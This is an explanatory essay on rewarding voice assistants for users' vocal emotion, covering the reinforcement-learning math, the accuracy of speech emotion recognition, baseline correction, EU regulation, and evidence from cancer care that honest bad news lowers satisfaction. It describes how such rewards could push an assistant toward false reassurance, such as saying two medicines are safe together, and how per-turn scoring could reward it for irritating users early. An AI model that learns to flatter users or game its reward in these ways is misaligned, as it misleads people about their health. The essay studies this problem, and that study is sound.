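# Rewarding a voice assistant for how users sound, or for what they would endorse on reflection

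## What the reward measures and what it is meant to stand for

Developers can train a voice assistant on how its users sound. After each of the assistant's replies, software estimates from the user's next words whether they sound pleased, calm, annoyed or upset, and the training process uses that estimate as a score. Training makes replies more likely in later conversations if users sound pleased after them, and less likely if users sound annoyed. This score is called an affect reward, because psychologists use "affect" to mean emotion and mood. Researchers in spoken dialogue have proposed affect rewards, and in 2024 the company Hume AI advertised a product in terms that come close to describing one. Affect rewards are attractive because they provide a steady supply of feedback that costs almost nothing to collect, but people can sound displeased by an answer they needed.

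Suppose a user with a headache asks a voice assistant whether it is safe to take two medicines together. The assistant correctly says no, and the user replies "Oh, great" in a flat, irritated voice. If the assistant had vaguely reassured the user that most people have no problem with common medicines, the user would have thanked it warmly and taken both. Judged by the user's voice alone, the reassurance would be the better reply. A week later, after a pharmacist has explained what the combination does, the same user would prefer the correct answer. Unwelcome news, corrections and refusals all create this problem, because the right response is likely to displease the user.

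### From a tone of voice to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model in training is the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability, depending on the conversation so far. The policy produces a response, the response receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. One standard version appears in Zhou, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *NARLE*, a Microsoft project that trained an email assistant on the emotion in its users' replies. With *s* for the situation, *a* for the response, π for the policy, θ for its adjustable parameters and *R* for the reward, the direction of each adjustment is

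∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ ln π(a|s) ]

Training computes the change in the parameters that would make this response more probable, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. If the reward is negative, the parameters move in the opposite direction. E is the average over many conversations.

Invented numbers show what this does to the medicines answer. Suppose the policy chooses between only two replies, the true warning with probability 0.80 and the reassurance with probability 0.20. An annoyed voice scores −0.6 and a warm one +0.5, whether or not the medicines are safe together. With a step size of 1 (far larger than a real training run would use) and the standard softmax formula for turning a model's internal scores into probabilities, one annoyed response to the warning cuts its probability from 0.80 to about 0.76. From the same starting point, one warm response to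 the reassurance cuts the warning's probability to about 0.64, because the formula moves a rare reply further than a common one.

To supply *R*, developers of language models commonly ask people to rate or compare responses, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The reward model can then score new responses that no person will check. Users can also supply the score implicitly, as a by-product of the conversation. In TRAILS's *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, Daumé, a language researcher, gives the everyday example of a listener who asks a speaker to repeat something, which implies that the first attempt failed.

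Zhou and colleagues built their reward from by-products of this sort. A filter picked out the sentences in a user's reply that were relevant to the assistant's task, and a classifier labelled the emotion in them positive, neutral or negative. The system converted that label to +1, 0 or −1 and credited it to the assistant's previous action. The same method applied to recordings instead of emails would produce an affect reward for voice. The filter was meant to exclude emotion that had nothing to do with the assistant, so Zhou and colleagues added sentences expressing a general good or bad mood to their training examples and labelled them neutral. Speech needs the same precaution, because the irritation in "Oh, great" might come from the headache, from a wasted trip to the pharmacy, or from the assistant's brusque manner. But a filter of this kind establishes only that the assistant's answer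 caused the annoyance, not whether the answer was at fault.

An assistant can also take the user's tone as an input, and may slow down or explain the danger more gently in response, even if its training score depends on something else. The problem in the medicines case arises when the assistant is scored on how the user sounds.

### What a listener hears and what a user would endorse

A classifier can detect expressed affect, the emotion that a listener or a classifier hears in a voice. Developers often reduce it to valence, a single number for how positive or negative the emotion is, commonly from −1 to +1. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ* covers a tool that the company withdrew in June 2026. It defines the tool's scores by how likely an average person would be to use a given emotion word for the expression, and warns that they are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing".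 Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* gives the same warning about the emotion labels in the company's conversational product.

Users can therefore sound as if they feel something they don't. A frightened user may thank the assistant in a bright, polite voice, and a relieved one may grunt. Satisfaction with the exchange is separate from both the user's emotion and how they sound, because it is a judgment about the assistant. The user with the headache may be annoyed at having to choose one medicine and still think the assistant did its job. Users can also be satisfied with a product that is bad for them. *Measuring Well-being*, a set of guidelines from the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit that Hume AI calls its companion, gives tobacco as an example of this and for that reason places user satisfaction among its less direct measures of well-being.

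Later endorsement is the hardest of these to observe and the closest to what most people would want from advice. A user's reflective interest is what the user would endorse about a response after learning the relevant facts and outcomes and having time to consider them. It is partly hypothetical, because many users never learn the facts. The user who took both medicines and happened to feel fine may always think well of the reassurance. Any measurement of reflective interest is only evidence of it and can be wrong. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* adopt a similar standard for the technology as a whole, holding that the people who live with it, once they have learned how it affects their everyday well-being, are the best judges of whether it still benefits them.

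Reflective interest covers more than accuracy. On reflection, the user might be glad of the warning but still object that the assistant delivered it coldly or failed to mention a safe alternative. Annoyance in the voice can be good evidence of such faults. But the builder's reward is a single number that combines annoyance at these faults, which the policy should learn from, with annoyance at the warning itself, which it should not.

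### Why developers want the signal

An affect reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal that matters. Developers use proxies when the goal itself is slow or expensive to measure. Few users stop to rate an answer, and Zhou and colleagues describe ratings as difficult to collect and possibly unreliable. They add that staff at commercial assistants are often not allowed to look at customers' data, which rules out ordinary hand-labelling. When only 15 per cent of requests produced feedback, their system eventually did about as well as when all of them did. When a third of that feedback was wrong, it learned more slowly and less accurately. However, the paper includes no test in which the errors all fall on one kind of answer, as we would expect if true warnings regularly annoy people.

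The case is stronger still for open-ended conversation, where there may be no other obvious score. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning for Open Dialogue Systems through Speech Stress Detection*, by Worgan and Moore, is an early proposal for filling this gap. A system that takes pizza orders can receive a large reward when the order is complete. Worgan and Moore had in mind a companion that would talk with one particular person indefinitely, with no end state and no objective measure of a successful conversation. They proposed giving it the task of keeping the user in a positive emotional state, with stress in the user's voice as the lasting signal.

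Their test was a small simulation of a user whose emotional state ranged from −1 (upset) to +1 (happy), conveyed through recordings of German speakers acting out stress or joy. The agent estimated the state from the pitch of half a second of speech, chose an utterance, and learned which utterances made the user happier. It was designed to experiment more freely the happier the user seemed, and otherwise to concentrate on cheering the user up. Within 800 exchanges it could hold the user's state above zero. Worgan and Moore acknowledge that the user was abstract and that acted emotion is easier to recognise than natural emotion. The simulation is also limited as a guide to the medicines case, because mood was the only thing that could go well or badly for this user. The user had no body for a medicine to harm and no later opinion of the conversation, so the design made pleasing the user the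 same as serving the user.

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, applied the idea to a system for a specific task, finding bus information by phone. They describe the conventional reward for such a system as a positive constant (such as 20) for success, zero or a penalty for failure, and −1 for every extra turn. Most of that reward arrives at the end of the call, so training is slow. Shi and Yu added the sentiment detected in each user turn as an immediate reward, reasoning that users are the ultimate judges of a dialogue system and that sentiment is "a direct reflection of user satisfaction". Once the detector exists, nobody has to label rewards by hand, and they expected the method to carry over to other tasks because sentiment does not depend on the user's goal. With simulated users, whose sentiment they sampled from real recordings, dialogues became shorter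 and more of them succeeded.

Of the 517 annotated turns behind the sentiment detector, 254 were neutral, 253 negative and only 10 positive. Shi and Yu note that people rarely get excited when talking to a bus information line, and they mainly wanted to detect displeasure so that the system could avoid it. Among the features that described the course of the dialogue, the most informative was how often the user had interrupted so far. A reward built on data like these is mostly a penalty for irritating people. This is sensible for bus times, since a caller who interrupts, or gives up on speaking and presses buttons, has usually been misheard. Sentiment can stand for satisfaction here because annoyance usually comes from a failure. Shi and Yu count the detector's independence from the task as an advantage, but it makes the method risky elsewhere, because a detector with no knowledge of the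 task cannot separate irritation at a misheard street name from irritation at a correct warning about medicines.

### Hume AI's aim and Cowen's argument

Hume AI made the most ambitious commercial statement of the idea in its March 2024 announcement, *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface*. The Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) is a conversational voice model that adjusts its words and tone to the user's emotional expression. The company said EVI "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Marketplace (2024) reported in July that Alan Cowen, then the company's chief executive, hoped more broadly for personal assistants that understand what someone wants and are optimised for that person's well-being.

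According to the announcement, Cowen argues that current AI systems depend on "superficial human ratings and instructions", which are prone to error and miss new ways of making people happy. A system that learns directly from proxies of human happiness would instead learn people's preferences from scratch and update its understanding with every new person and use. Cowen's 2022 essay, *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, had contrasted the same proposal with feeds that maximise time on an app. Such a feed counts an angry user as engaged, whereas an algorithm trained on emotional behaviour could treat the anger as a sign that something had gone wrong.

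The argument is persuasive against engagement but only partly persuasive against human ratings. The person in the conversation has a stake that a hired rater lacks, and a sigh may reveal dissatisfaction that nobody would bother to type into a form. But a rater who sees the medicines exchange has no headache and no wish to take both tablets, and can look up the interaction. That distance is an advantage on a hard turn. A user's reaction in the first second after bad news is also about as superficial as a judgment can be, in the sense that it is formed quickly and on little information.

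A deeper premise of the argument is that a preference is whatever will make a person happier, more amused or more awed, as Cowen told Every, an online publication. Many philosophers would dispute that, since people also want things that do not cheer them up, such as the truth about their health. Even someone who accepts Cowen's view should hesitate over a score taken just after the assistant speaks. The user who got the reassurance was happier for a minute and then ill. If happiness is the goal, happiness well after the call also counts, so the argument supports measuring emotion over that longer period.

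The guidelines of the Hume Initiative come to much the same conclusion. They note that developers can measure expressive behaviour often and passively, and that it is less distorted than self-report by people's tendency to flatter themselves or give the answer the questioner seems to want. But they advise pairing it with self-report, caution that valence alone is often insufficient, and recommend measuring emotions days or weeks after use where possible, because immediate and long-term effects can differ. They also list accurate beliefs among the things worth tracking. A reward based on affect alone would fit poorly with this advice. According to its *Use case guidelines*, Hume AI requires its commercial customers to follow the Initiative's guidelines.

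### What is public about current practice

Hume AI has since described its training differently. In *Introducing EVI 3*, a May 2025 post, Cowen reported that the company had used reinforcement learning to teach the new model the "preferred qualities" of any human voice. The post does not mention users' live reactions as a source of reward. Cowen left in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, citing a Wired report, said he was joining Google DeepMind, which also licensed Hume AI's technology. Hume AI (2026) named Andrew Ettinger as the new chief executive and discussed expanding its research services. In *About*, the company now presents itself as a supplier of data and evaluation for other developers' voice models, though it still states there that "algorithms should be guided by our emotions".

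Ettinger set out the current position in July 2026, in Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*. The paper argues that emotional quality needs a reward in training for every turn, and that the reward should come from people who listen to the audio and judge whether the assistant's delivery suited the moment. A listener's opinion of the assistant thus replaces the user's reaction, which was the evidence in the 2024 announcement. This brings back human ratings, though in far greater detail than the kind Cowen called superficial. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports 785,000 ratings of synthetic speech and 48,000 of speech-to-speech models, and offers the platform behind them to laboratories for reinforcement learning.

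Ettinger also wants to keep the emotional reward separable from the task reward, so that a model cannot score well on warmth by abandoning the task, or on the task by disregarding an upset customer's feelings. In the medicines example, one score would record whether the assistant gave the warning and another whether it sounded steady and considerate while giving it. That is a better design than a single number from the user's voice. However, Hume AI does not explain how to keep training on both scores from improving one while worsening the other.

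It is not publicly known whether Hume AI ever trained a released model on its users' vocal reactions, and the same is true of deployed voice assistants in general. The 2024 sentence comes from a product announcement that does not describe a reward function. Hume AI's *Privacy* states that anonymised EVI conversations help improve the company's models unless a customer opts out. The same page also says that the company does not train on data customers submit through its API. Neither passage mentions emotion as a reward. Other developers disclose that they reuse conversations. Mistral AI's *Do you use my voice messages to train your models?* confirms that recordings from its free, Pro and student plans may be used for training by default. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study of privacy policies which found that six leading American companies fed users'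 inputs back into their models, and that transparency was generally lacking. These disclosures are weak evidence that emotion is used as a reward, because a recording can train a model to transcribe speech or pronounce names without anyone scoring the speaker's mood.

The components of an affect reward can be bought. Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* advertises scores for expressions such as frustration, interest and joy, each matched to the second of speech it came from. It offers them both for guiding live replies and for preparing recordings for training. To build the reward, a developer only needs to join each score to a log of what the assistant said just before it.

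## Turning a voice into a score

Turning a voice into a score is harder than joining the scores to a log. Software has to find the user's reply in the recording, describe its sound in numbers, estimate an emotion from those numbers and convert the estimate into a reward. The developer makes a choice at each step, sometimes without noticing, and each choice introduces its own errors.

### From a reply to a reward

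Before software can score the user's "Oh, great" reply to the medicines warning, it must cut the reply out of the call. If it keeps only the words, it loses the sigh before them, which may have been the clearest sign of annoyance, but a longer clip may include the assistant's own voice or a television in the room.

The next step turns the clip into numbers. One approach measures pitch, loudness and speaking rate directly. *EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that angry speech usually has high energy and sharp intonation, while sad speech tends to be low and slow. Most current systems instead use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a large speech model, trained beforehand on other tasks, produces for a stretch of sound. *EMO-RL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard recipe as training a small emotion classifier on top of such a model.

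Many systems also use an embedding of the transcript, because words carry a lot of information about valence. But a model may then rely too heavily on the words. *Audio System One Model* (Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio language models, which accept a recording together with a written question about it. The best of them kept 84 per cent of its score on podcast speech when given only the transcript. A model that relies mostly on the words could easily score a sarcastic "Oh, great" as pleasure.

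The classifier then predicts either an emotion category or a valence. It learns from clips labelled by listeners, who often disagree. Listeners reached no consensus on 15,932 clips, about 19 per cent of the training data used in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025). A developer can discard such clips or train on the share of votes each emotion received. If two of five listeners hear anger, two hear sadness and one hears no particular emotion, the target becomes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that replacing vote shares with a single label per clip worsened their classifiers' scores by about 8 per cent on average, more than any other change they tried.

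A category still has to become a number. Zhou and colleagues used +1, 0 and −1 for their email assistant, but surprise has no obvious place on that scale. There is also a choice between scoring the likeliest emotion and averaging over all of them. Suppose the classifier gives anger a probability of 0.40, neutral 0.35 and joy 0.25. Scoring the likeliest label gives −1. The average, with *p(c)* for the probability of each emotion and *v(c)* for its value, is

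r = Σ p(c) · v(c) = 0.40 × (−1) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.15

The average reflects the classifier's uncertainty, so it is usually the better choice if the probabilities are trustworthy. They were not trustworthy for the six audio language models that Bellver-Soler and colleagues tested. A constant guess based only on how common each emotion is came closer to the listeners' votes than any of the six models did.

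Finally, the software assigns the score to the assistant's most recent reply, but the user may be reacting to an earlier turn, a long pause before the answer, or a child pulling at their sleeve.

### Accuracy on natural speech

The largest recent public test of emotion recognition from speech is a competition at the 2025 Interspeech conference, which used spontaneous speech from podcasts. It attracted 93 research teams, according to Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. One task was to assign each clip to one of eight emotions. The test set held 400 clips of each emotion, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The winners, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, combined 14 models and labelled 43.2 per cent of the clips correctly.

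That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because most everyday speech is neutral, and neutral speech is easier to get right. A three-model system by Feng and colleagues reached 57 per cent on development data with a more natural mix of emotions. But the figure is also too optimistic, because the test set left out clips on which listeners could not agree, and a live assistant cannot leave them out. The clips were also fairly long, coming from a podcast collection that averages about five and a half seconds per clip, whereas "Oh, great" takes less than one.

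There is little sign of a large improvement since then. Researchers often report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms for each emotion and gives every emotion equal weight. The competition's winners scored 0.43. In October 2026 Bellver-Soler and colleagues compared systems on other clips from the same podcast collection, and the best scored 0.40. The best of six audio language models without special training scored 0.31, but all six had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may do better.

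A reward based on valence can tolerate many of these mistakes, since confusing contempt with disgust hardly changes the number. The competition's second task is therefore a better guide. Entrants predicted valence on a scale from 1 to 7, and the organisers measured agreement with listeners by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). With *x* for the predictions and *y* for the listeners' ratings,

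CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / [ var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))² ]

A concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 1 means identical ratings, and 0 means no agreement. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC also falls when predictions are consistently too high or bunch around the middle. The winning entry, described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), reached 0.64 for valence. That is good enough to detect a trend over thousands of replies, but a weak basis for judging a single reply.

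Models score much better on acted speech than on natural speech. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained and tested one audio language model on 35 collections of recordings in 15 languages. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.66 on acted speech and 0.40 on natural speech. Vendors' figures can be even higher. Biometric Update's *The rise of emotion as a trust signal* reports that Valence AI claims 92 per cent accuracy on internal benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 academic study of real voice messages, in which the best model reached 42.58 per cent. The article warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy depends on the number of emotions, the speakers and whether the speech was staged. A system that only has to tell calm from upset would be right half the time by guessing. A buyer should therefore ask which emotions the vendor tested, on whose speech, and how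 it handled clips that listeners disagreed about.

### What speakers feel and what listeners hear

All the figures for natural speech measure agreement with listeners. They leave open whether the listeners were right about the speaker.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how well models trained on listeners' emotion ratings predict speakers' own ratings. One of their datasets contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes, each followed by the speaker's rating of how they felt. A language model trained on podcast listeners' ratings, working from the transcripts, agreed well with outside listeners about valence, meaning how positive or negative someone feels, but much less with the speakers. Its concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.64 with listeners and 0.31 with speakers. For a model that used the audio, the valence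 scores were 0.42 and 0.26. Its score for arousal, meaning how calm or excited someone is, fell from 0.48 with listeners to almost zero with speakers.

Part of the gap comes from the method, because listeners rated short segments and speakers rated the whole monologue. But averaging the listeners' ratings over each monologue only raised their agreement with speakers on valence from 0.30 to 0.35. Agreement was 0.78 in a second dataset, where actors rated their own emotions while watching the recordings back, and so judged themselves partly from the outside, as a listener would.

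The most encouraging result is that the best model judged valence better when the speech mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5. In the monologues, the best model's agreement with the speakers' own valence was close to zero at levels 1 and 2 but rose to 0.8 at level 5. News about one's health probably belongs near the top of that scale, and a request to set a timer near the bottom. Still, language models outperformed the audio model at every level, and they would have very little text to work with if a user said two words, since the monologues averaged 275.

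Studies of writing also find a gap between the emotions people report and those others perceive. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that neither human annotators nor language models reliably identified the emotions writers reported for their own texts. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' labels for their own messages in simulated customer-service exchanges with outside annotators' labels. The annotators missed some emotions that customers often reported, including fear and relief. Both matter for the medicines warning, which might frighten a user at first and later relieve them.

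### Errors that do not average out

Training on thousands of conversations cancels some errors, and a little algebra shows which. If the policy chooses between a warning and a reassurance, and gives the warning probability *p*, the average push on the warning's internal score is

p(1 − p) × (R_warning − R_reassurance)

With the earlier invented numbers, this is 0.80 × 0.20 × (−0.6 − 0.5) = −0.176, a push away from the warning. The damaging errors are those that change the difference between the two rewards, because the rewards affect the average push only through that difference. A poor microphone that lowers both rewards by 0.3 makes individual updates noisier but leaves the average push unchanged.

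A mood that a user brings from elsewhere often affects the scores of both replies equally, so it cancels out when the replies are compared. It doesn't cancel out when users in a particular mood tend to get a particular kind of reply. For example, people who ask about combining medicines are often already unwell, and they are also the people who get warnings. If a developer pools many calls to train a reward model, the model may learn to associate warnings with unhappy voices, even where the warnings caused none of the unhappiness.

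Politeness shrinks the difference between the scores for good and bad answers. A user who thanks the assistant just as brightly for a wrong answer as for a right one teaches it nothing. A naturally flat voice, or one flattened by Parkinson's disease or depression, also shrinks the difference. If a user's scores vary half as much, the training signal is half as strong, and that user influences the assistant less than someone more expressive. Sarcasm can make a bad answer score higher than a good one. Because sarcasm is most likely after a failure, a system that takes sarcastic words literally will tend to reward the assistant's mistakes.

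Language and culture affect both the voice and the labels. Six of the seven natural-speech collections in *VoxEmo* are in English or Mandarin. The seventh, in Urdu, has 400 clips totaling about 18 minutes, so the published accuracy figures are a poor guide for most languages. Biometric Update says that a raised voice can mean anger or enthusiasm, and that a pause may mean something different when a person is speaking a second language.

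Even a correct label doesn't show whether the user resents the warning or the way the assistant gave it. A developer could give an audio language model the whole conversation and ask it which. Bellver-Soler and colleagues did not test questions about what a speaker is referring to, so their scores don't show how reliable the model's answer would be.

### Scoring the change from a user's baseline

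A common-sense correction is to score each reply against how that user normally sounds. If *v* is the valence of the new reply, and *m* and *s* are the average and spread of the user's earlier valence scores, the corrected score is

d = (v − m) / s

Subtracting *m* removes anything constant about the user, such as a gloomy-sounding voice or a bad mood that lasts the whole call. In the pooled data described above, this removes much of the false link between warnings and unhappiness. Dividing by *s* restores the influence of people with flat voices, although it also magnifies the classifier's errors about them. Both steps compare each user with themselves, whereas normalising rewards across candidate responses compares several replies to the same request.

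The correction adds noise. If the errors in the readings are independent and have equal variance, subtracting a single earlier reading doubles the error variance, while subtracting the average of five raises it by a fifth. Another option is to tell the classifier who is speaking and let it work out the adjustment. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues added a numerical description of the speaker's voice, agreement on valence in their validation data fell from 0.73 to 0.70. They attribute this partly to overfitting, because about a quarter of the speakers supplied 80 per cent of the clips.

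If the developer uses the user's previous turn as the baseline and trains on the total for the whole call, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last valence minus the first. The assistant then gains nothing by annoying the user early on. But if the developer credits each turn separately, the assistant can gain from an irritating reply, because it lowers the baseline for the next one. Users who begin a call unusually upset also tend to sound calmer a minute later whatever the assistant does, and subtracting the baseline rewards the assistant for that.

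Baseline correction doesn't correct for sarcasm, or for politeness that appears only after bad news, and it doesn't separate annoyance at the news from annoyance at the assistant. The user with the headache was calm before the warning and irritated after it, so the corrected score accurately shows a drop.

Better measurement would not solve that last problem, because felt emotion is not the same as reflective interest. If a sensor read felt emotion without error and found that the user felt −0.6 after the warning and +0.5 after the reassurance, training would still push the policy away from the warning. If politeness had previously hidden half the difference, the perfect sensor would double the push, from −0.088 to −0.176. More accurate readings help when feelings follow the quality of the answer, but they can make training worse on a hard turn, where the right response is likely to displease.

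### What a developer may collect

In the European Union, the law may also prohibit the measurement. The EU AI Act regulates systems that infer emotions from biometric data, which can include voice. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, such systems are always high-risk under the Act unless they fall under its ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but it would otherwise rule out rewarding an assistant for emotions inferred from the voices of office staff or school pupils.

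An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their developers substantially modify them later. Developers retrain assistants often, so they will need advice on what counts as a substantial modification. The workplace and education ban remains in force. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, notes that the changes did not roll back any rules that already applied.

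Organisations using emotion recognition have also had to inform the people exposed to it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. They must do so no later than the first interaction or exposure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's guidelines. For a voice assistant, that means giving notice before the software scores the first reply.

Telling users about a practice does not mean they have consented to it. Data-protection law separately requires a developer to have a lawful basis for recording a voice, inferring an emotion and training on the result. Whatever the legal minimum, a general statement that conversations may improve the product does not tell users that software will score their tone. A separate opt-in would be clearer, but it could skew the data, because people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and some may change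 how they speak once they know.

Baseline correction also adds a privacy problem, because a baseline drawn from a user's earlier calls is a record of their moods. Biometric Update warns that systems that combine tone with transcripts and account history build a behavioural portrait of a person. A developer can avoid keeping such a record by calculating the baseline within each call and deleting it at the end, but then has nothing to compare the user's first reply with.

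## Unwelcome news the user needs

The user's irritation at the medicines warning is mainly a reaction to a fact about the two medicines, which would have been true even if the assistant had not mentioned it. An affect reward nevertheless penalises the reply that revealed it.

Rewarding a voice assistant for how users sound can penalise it for giving them bad news they need. Suppose a user asks for a reminder tomorrow to finish a college application. The application was due at noon yesterday, but the college accepts late ones until Friday for a fee of £30. If the assistant explains this, the user groans. If it just sets the reminder, the user says "perfect, thanks". The user has missed the deadline either way, so a fair comparison would count only the difference between the two replies, which is the chance to apply by Friday. But users can only react to what they know, so a reward based on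 how they sound counts the missed deadline against the reply that mentioned it. It also misses the benefit of that reply, because the scoring is finished long before Friday.

Some of the benefit may arrive sooner. If the assistant immediately helps with the late application, the user may hang up relieved, and a developer who scores the whole call will count that relief. A developer who scores each turn separately will reward the help but still penalise the news that made it possible. With the medicines, even scoring the whole call may not be enough, because a user who avoids a dangerous combination has an uneventful evening and doesn't sound relieved about the harm they avoided.

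Sometimes the user is right to groan at the assistant, for example if it promised to remind them about the application last week and didn't. But a reward based on how the user sounds still penalizes the wrong turn, because the user was content when the assistant failed and became annoyed only when it admitted the failure.

The misplaced penalty does little harm when the assistant has only one possible answer, such as a departure time read from a timetable. It does more harm when the assistant can choose whether to volunteer a fact, when to mention it and how definite to be.

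### Dislike of the messenger

People misplace blame in a similar way. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments in which people tended to dislike those who brought them bad news, even when the messengers were plainly innocent. In the first experiment, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether the participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Participants who lost rated the colleague less likeable than winners did.

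The dislike was specific to the messenger. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes a scenario in which participants imagined one nurse telling them the result of a skin biopsy while another was there to schedule a follow-up appointment. When the news was bad, only the nurse who delivered it became less likeable. John and colleagues also separated the effect from the dislike people feel when they hear something they disagree with, which matters more for corrections. They found more dislike when the news was unexpected, and trace part of the dislike to a desire to make sense of chance events. Participants who lost a bet on the number of words in a newspaper headline thought the researcher who told them had been hoping they would lose.

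These experiments used small stakes or imagined scenes, and they measured opinions of human messengers rather than emotion in anyone's voice. They suggest that an assistant that delivers surprising bad news will attract some undeserved hostility. But even if every user were fair to messengers, a reward based on how users sound would still penalize the assistant for bad news, because disappointment alone is enough to make a voice sound negative.

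### Evidence from cancer care

Doctors face the same problem with much more at stake. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed two videos of about four minutes each to 100 patients with advanced cancer at a hospital in Houston. In each video, an actor playing a doctor talked to a patient who had been through several lines of chemotherapy and was too weak to be a good candidate for more. One doctor said explicitly that no treatment options remained. The other added vague information about possible future treatments if the patient grew stronger. Both made five empathetic statements and held the same posture, and the actors swapped scripts for half of the viewers.

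Viewers scored each doctor's compassion from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). The median was 15 for the more optimistic message and 23 for the less optimistic one. After the optimistic message 63 patients rated the doctor trustworthy, compared with 39 after the other. The optimistic doctor was preferred by 57 patients and the less optimistic one by 22, while 21 had no preference. The viewers had been through many such conversations, and people hearing bad news for the first time might react differently. Their ratings reflect a dislike of the less optimistic message even though they knew it had nothing to do with their own illness.

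The order of the videos mattered about as much as the message. Whichever doctor came second got a median score of 14, against 23 for the doctor who came first. Tanco and colleagues suggest that people may need to hear difficult things more than once before they can accept them, though they call the finding preliminary because other video studies have not shown it. If they are right, an affect reward measures the user's reaction just after they first hear the news, when they are least ready to accept it.

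In real consultations the effect looks smaller. *The influence of “bad news” and “neutral/good news” on patients' perception* (Tranberg, Ekedahl and colleagues, 2024) reports how 186 cancer outpatients in Sweden rated their doctors' empathy on a scale from 10 to 50. The median was 44 among the 31 patients who had received bad news and 48 among the rest, although the bad-news consultations were typically 15 minutes longer. The groups also differed in other ways; for instance, all but one of the 62 men with prostate cancer had received good or neutral news. Patients filled in the form after going home, which gave them some time to recover, whereas a voice assistant's reward would come within seconds.

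A slightly lower rating for telling the truth would matter little if it did not influence what people are told. The evidence about what satisfied patients believe is more worrying. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, analysed interviews with 1,193 American patients who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can extend life in such cases, usually by weeks or months, but it does not cure the disease. Interviewers asked the patients how likely they thought a cure was, and 69 per cent of those with lung cancer and 81 per cent of those with colorectal cancer did not give the accurate answer, "not at all likely".

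The patients also rated their doctors' communication on a scale from 0 to 100. Among lung cancer patients, 61 per cent of those who gave a score below 80 had an inaccurate expectation of cure, compared with 74 per cent of those who gave a perfect 100. The figures for colorectal cancer were 72 and 85 per cent. After adjustment for factors such as age and ethnicity, the odds of an inaccurate expectation were 1.9 times as high among patients who gave the perfect score. Two of the five questions behind the score asked how often the doctors explained things understandably and gave as much information as the patient wanted, so many patients gave full marks for explanation while misunderstanding whether their treatment was likely to cure them.

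The misunderstanding can change what people choose. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research finding that patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1 per cent chance of cure, but would refuse it for a substantially longer life without a cure. Some patients may therefore have endured chemotherapy they would have declined if they had understood it.

Weeks and colleagues did not record what the doctors said, so they could not show that optimistic doctors caused the false beliefs. Hopeful people may both expect to be cured and rate their doctors generously. The Houston trial weakens that explanation, because it assigned the messages at random and the vaguer one still led to more trust. A later study, *Clinicians’ and Advanced Cancer Patients’ Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, found a similar pattern among 986 patients. About three-quarters misjudged whether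 their treatment could cure them, and those who were more optimistic about their survival and quality of life were more satisfied with their oncologists' care.

All of these studies used questionnaires, which give people a chance to judge the doctor separately from the diagnosis. People have much less chance to do this in their tone of voice, so a reward based on how they sound is probably at least as likely to penalize unwelcome news. Weeks and colleagues warn that honest oncologists may receive lower ratings as health services measure satisfaction more closely. A doctor can still choose to be honest despite low ratings, but an assistant trained on those ratings can't unless the developer builds in that independence.

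### When the messenger is an AI system

AI systems already break unwelcome news. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, patients gave chatbots screenshots of their test reports to interpret before a clinician had explained them. But HealthDay's *Most Patients Want Docs To Break Cancer News Directly* (2026) reports that most patients want to hear about cancer directly from a doctor rather than through an online portal. Focus group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* were open to a virtual human for routine questions about medication, but did not want it to replace clinicians in delivering sensitive or high-stakes information.

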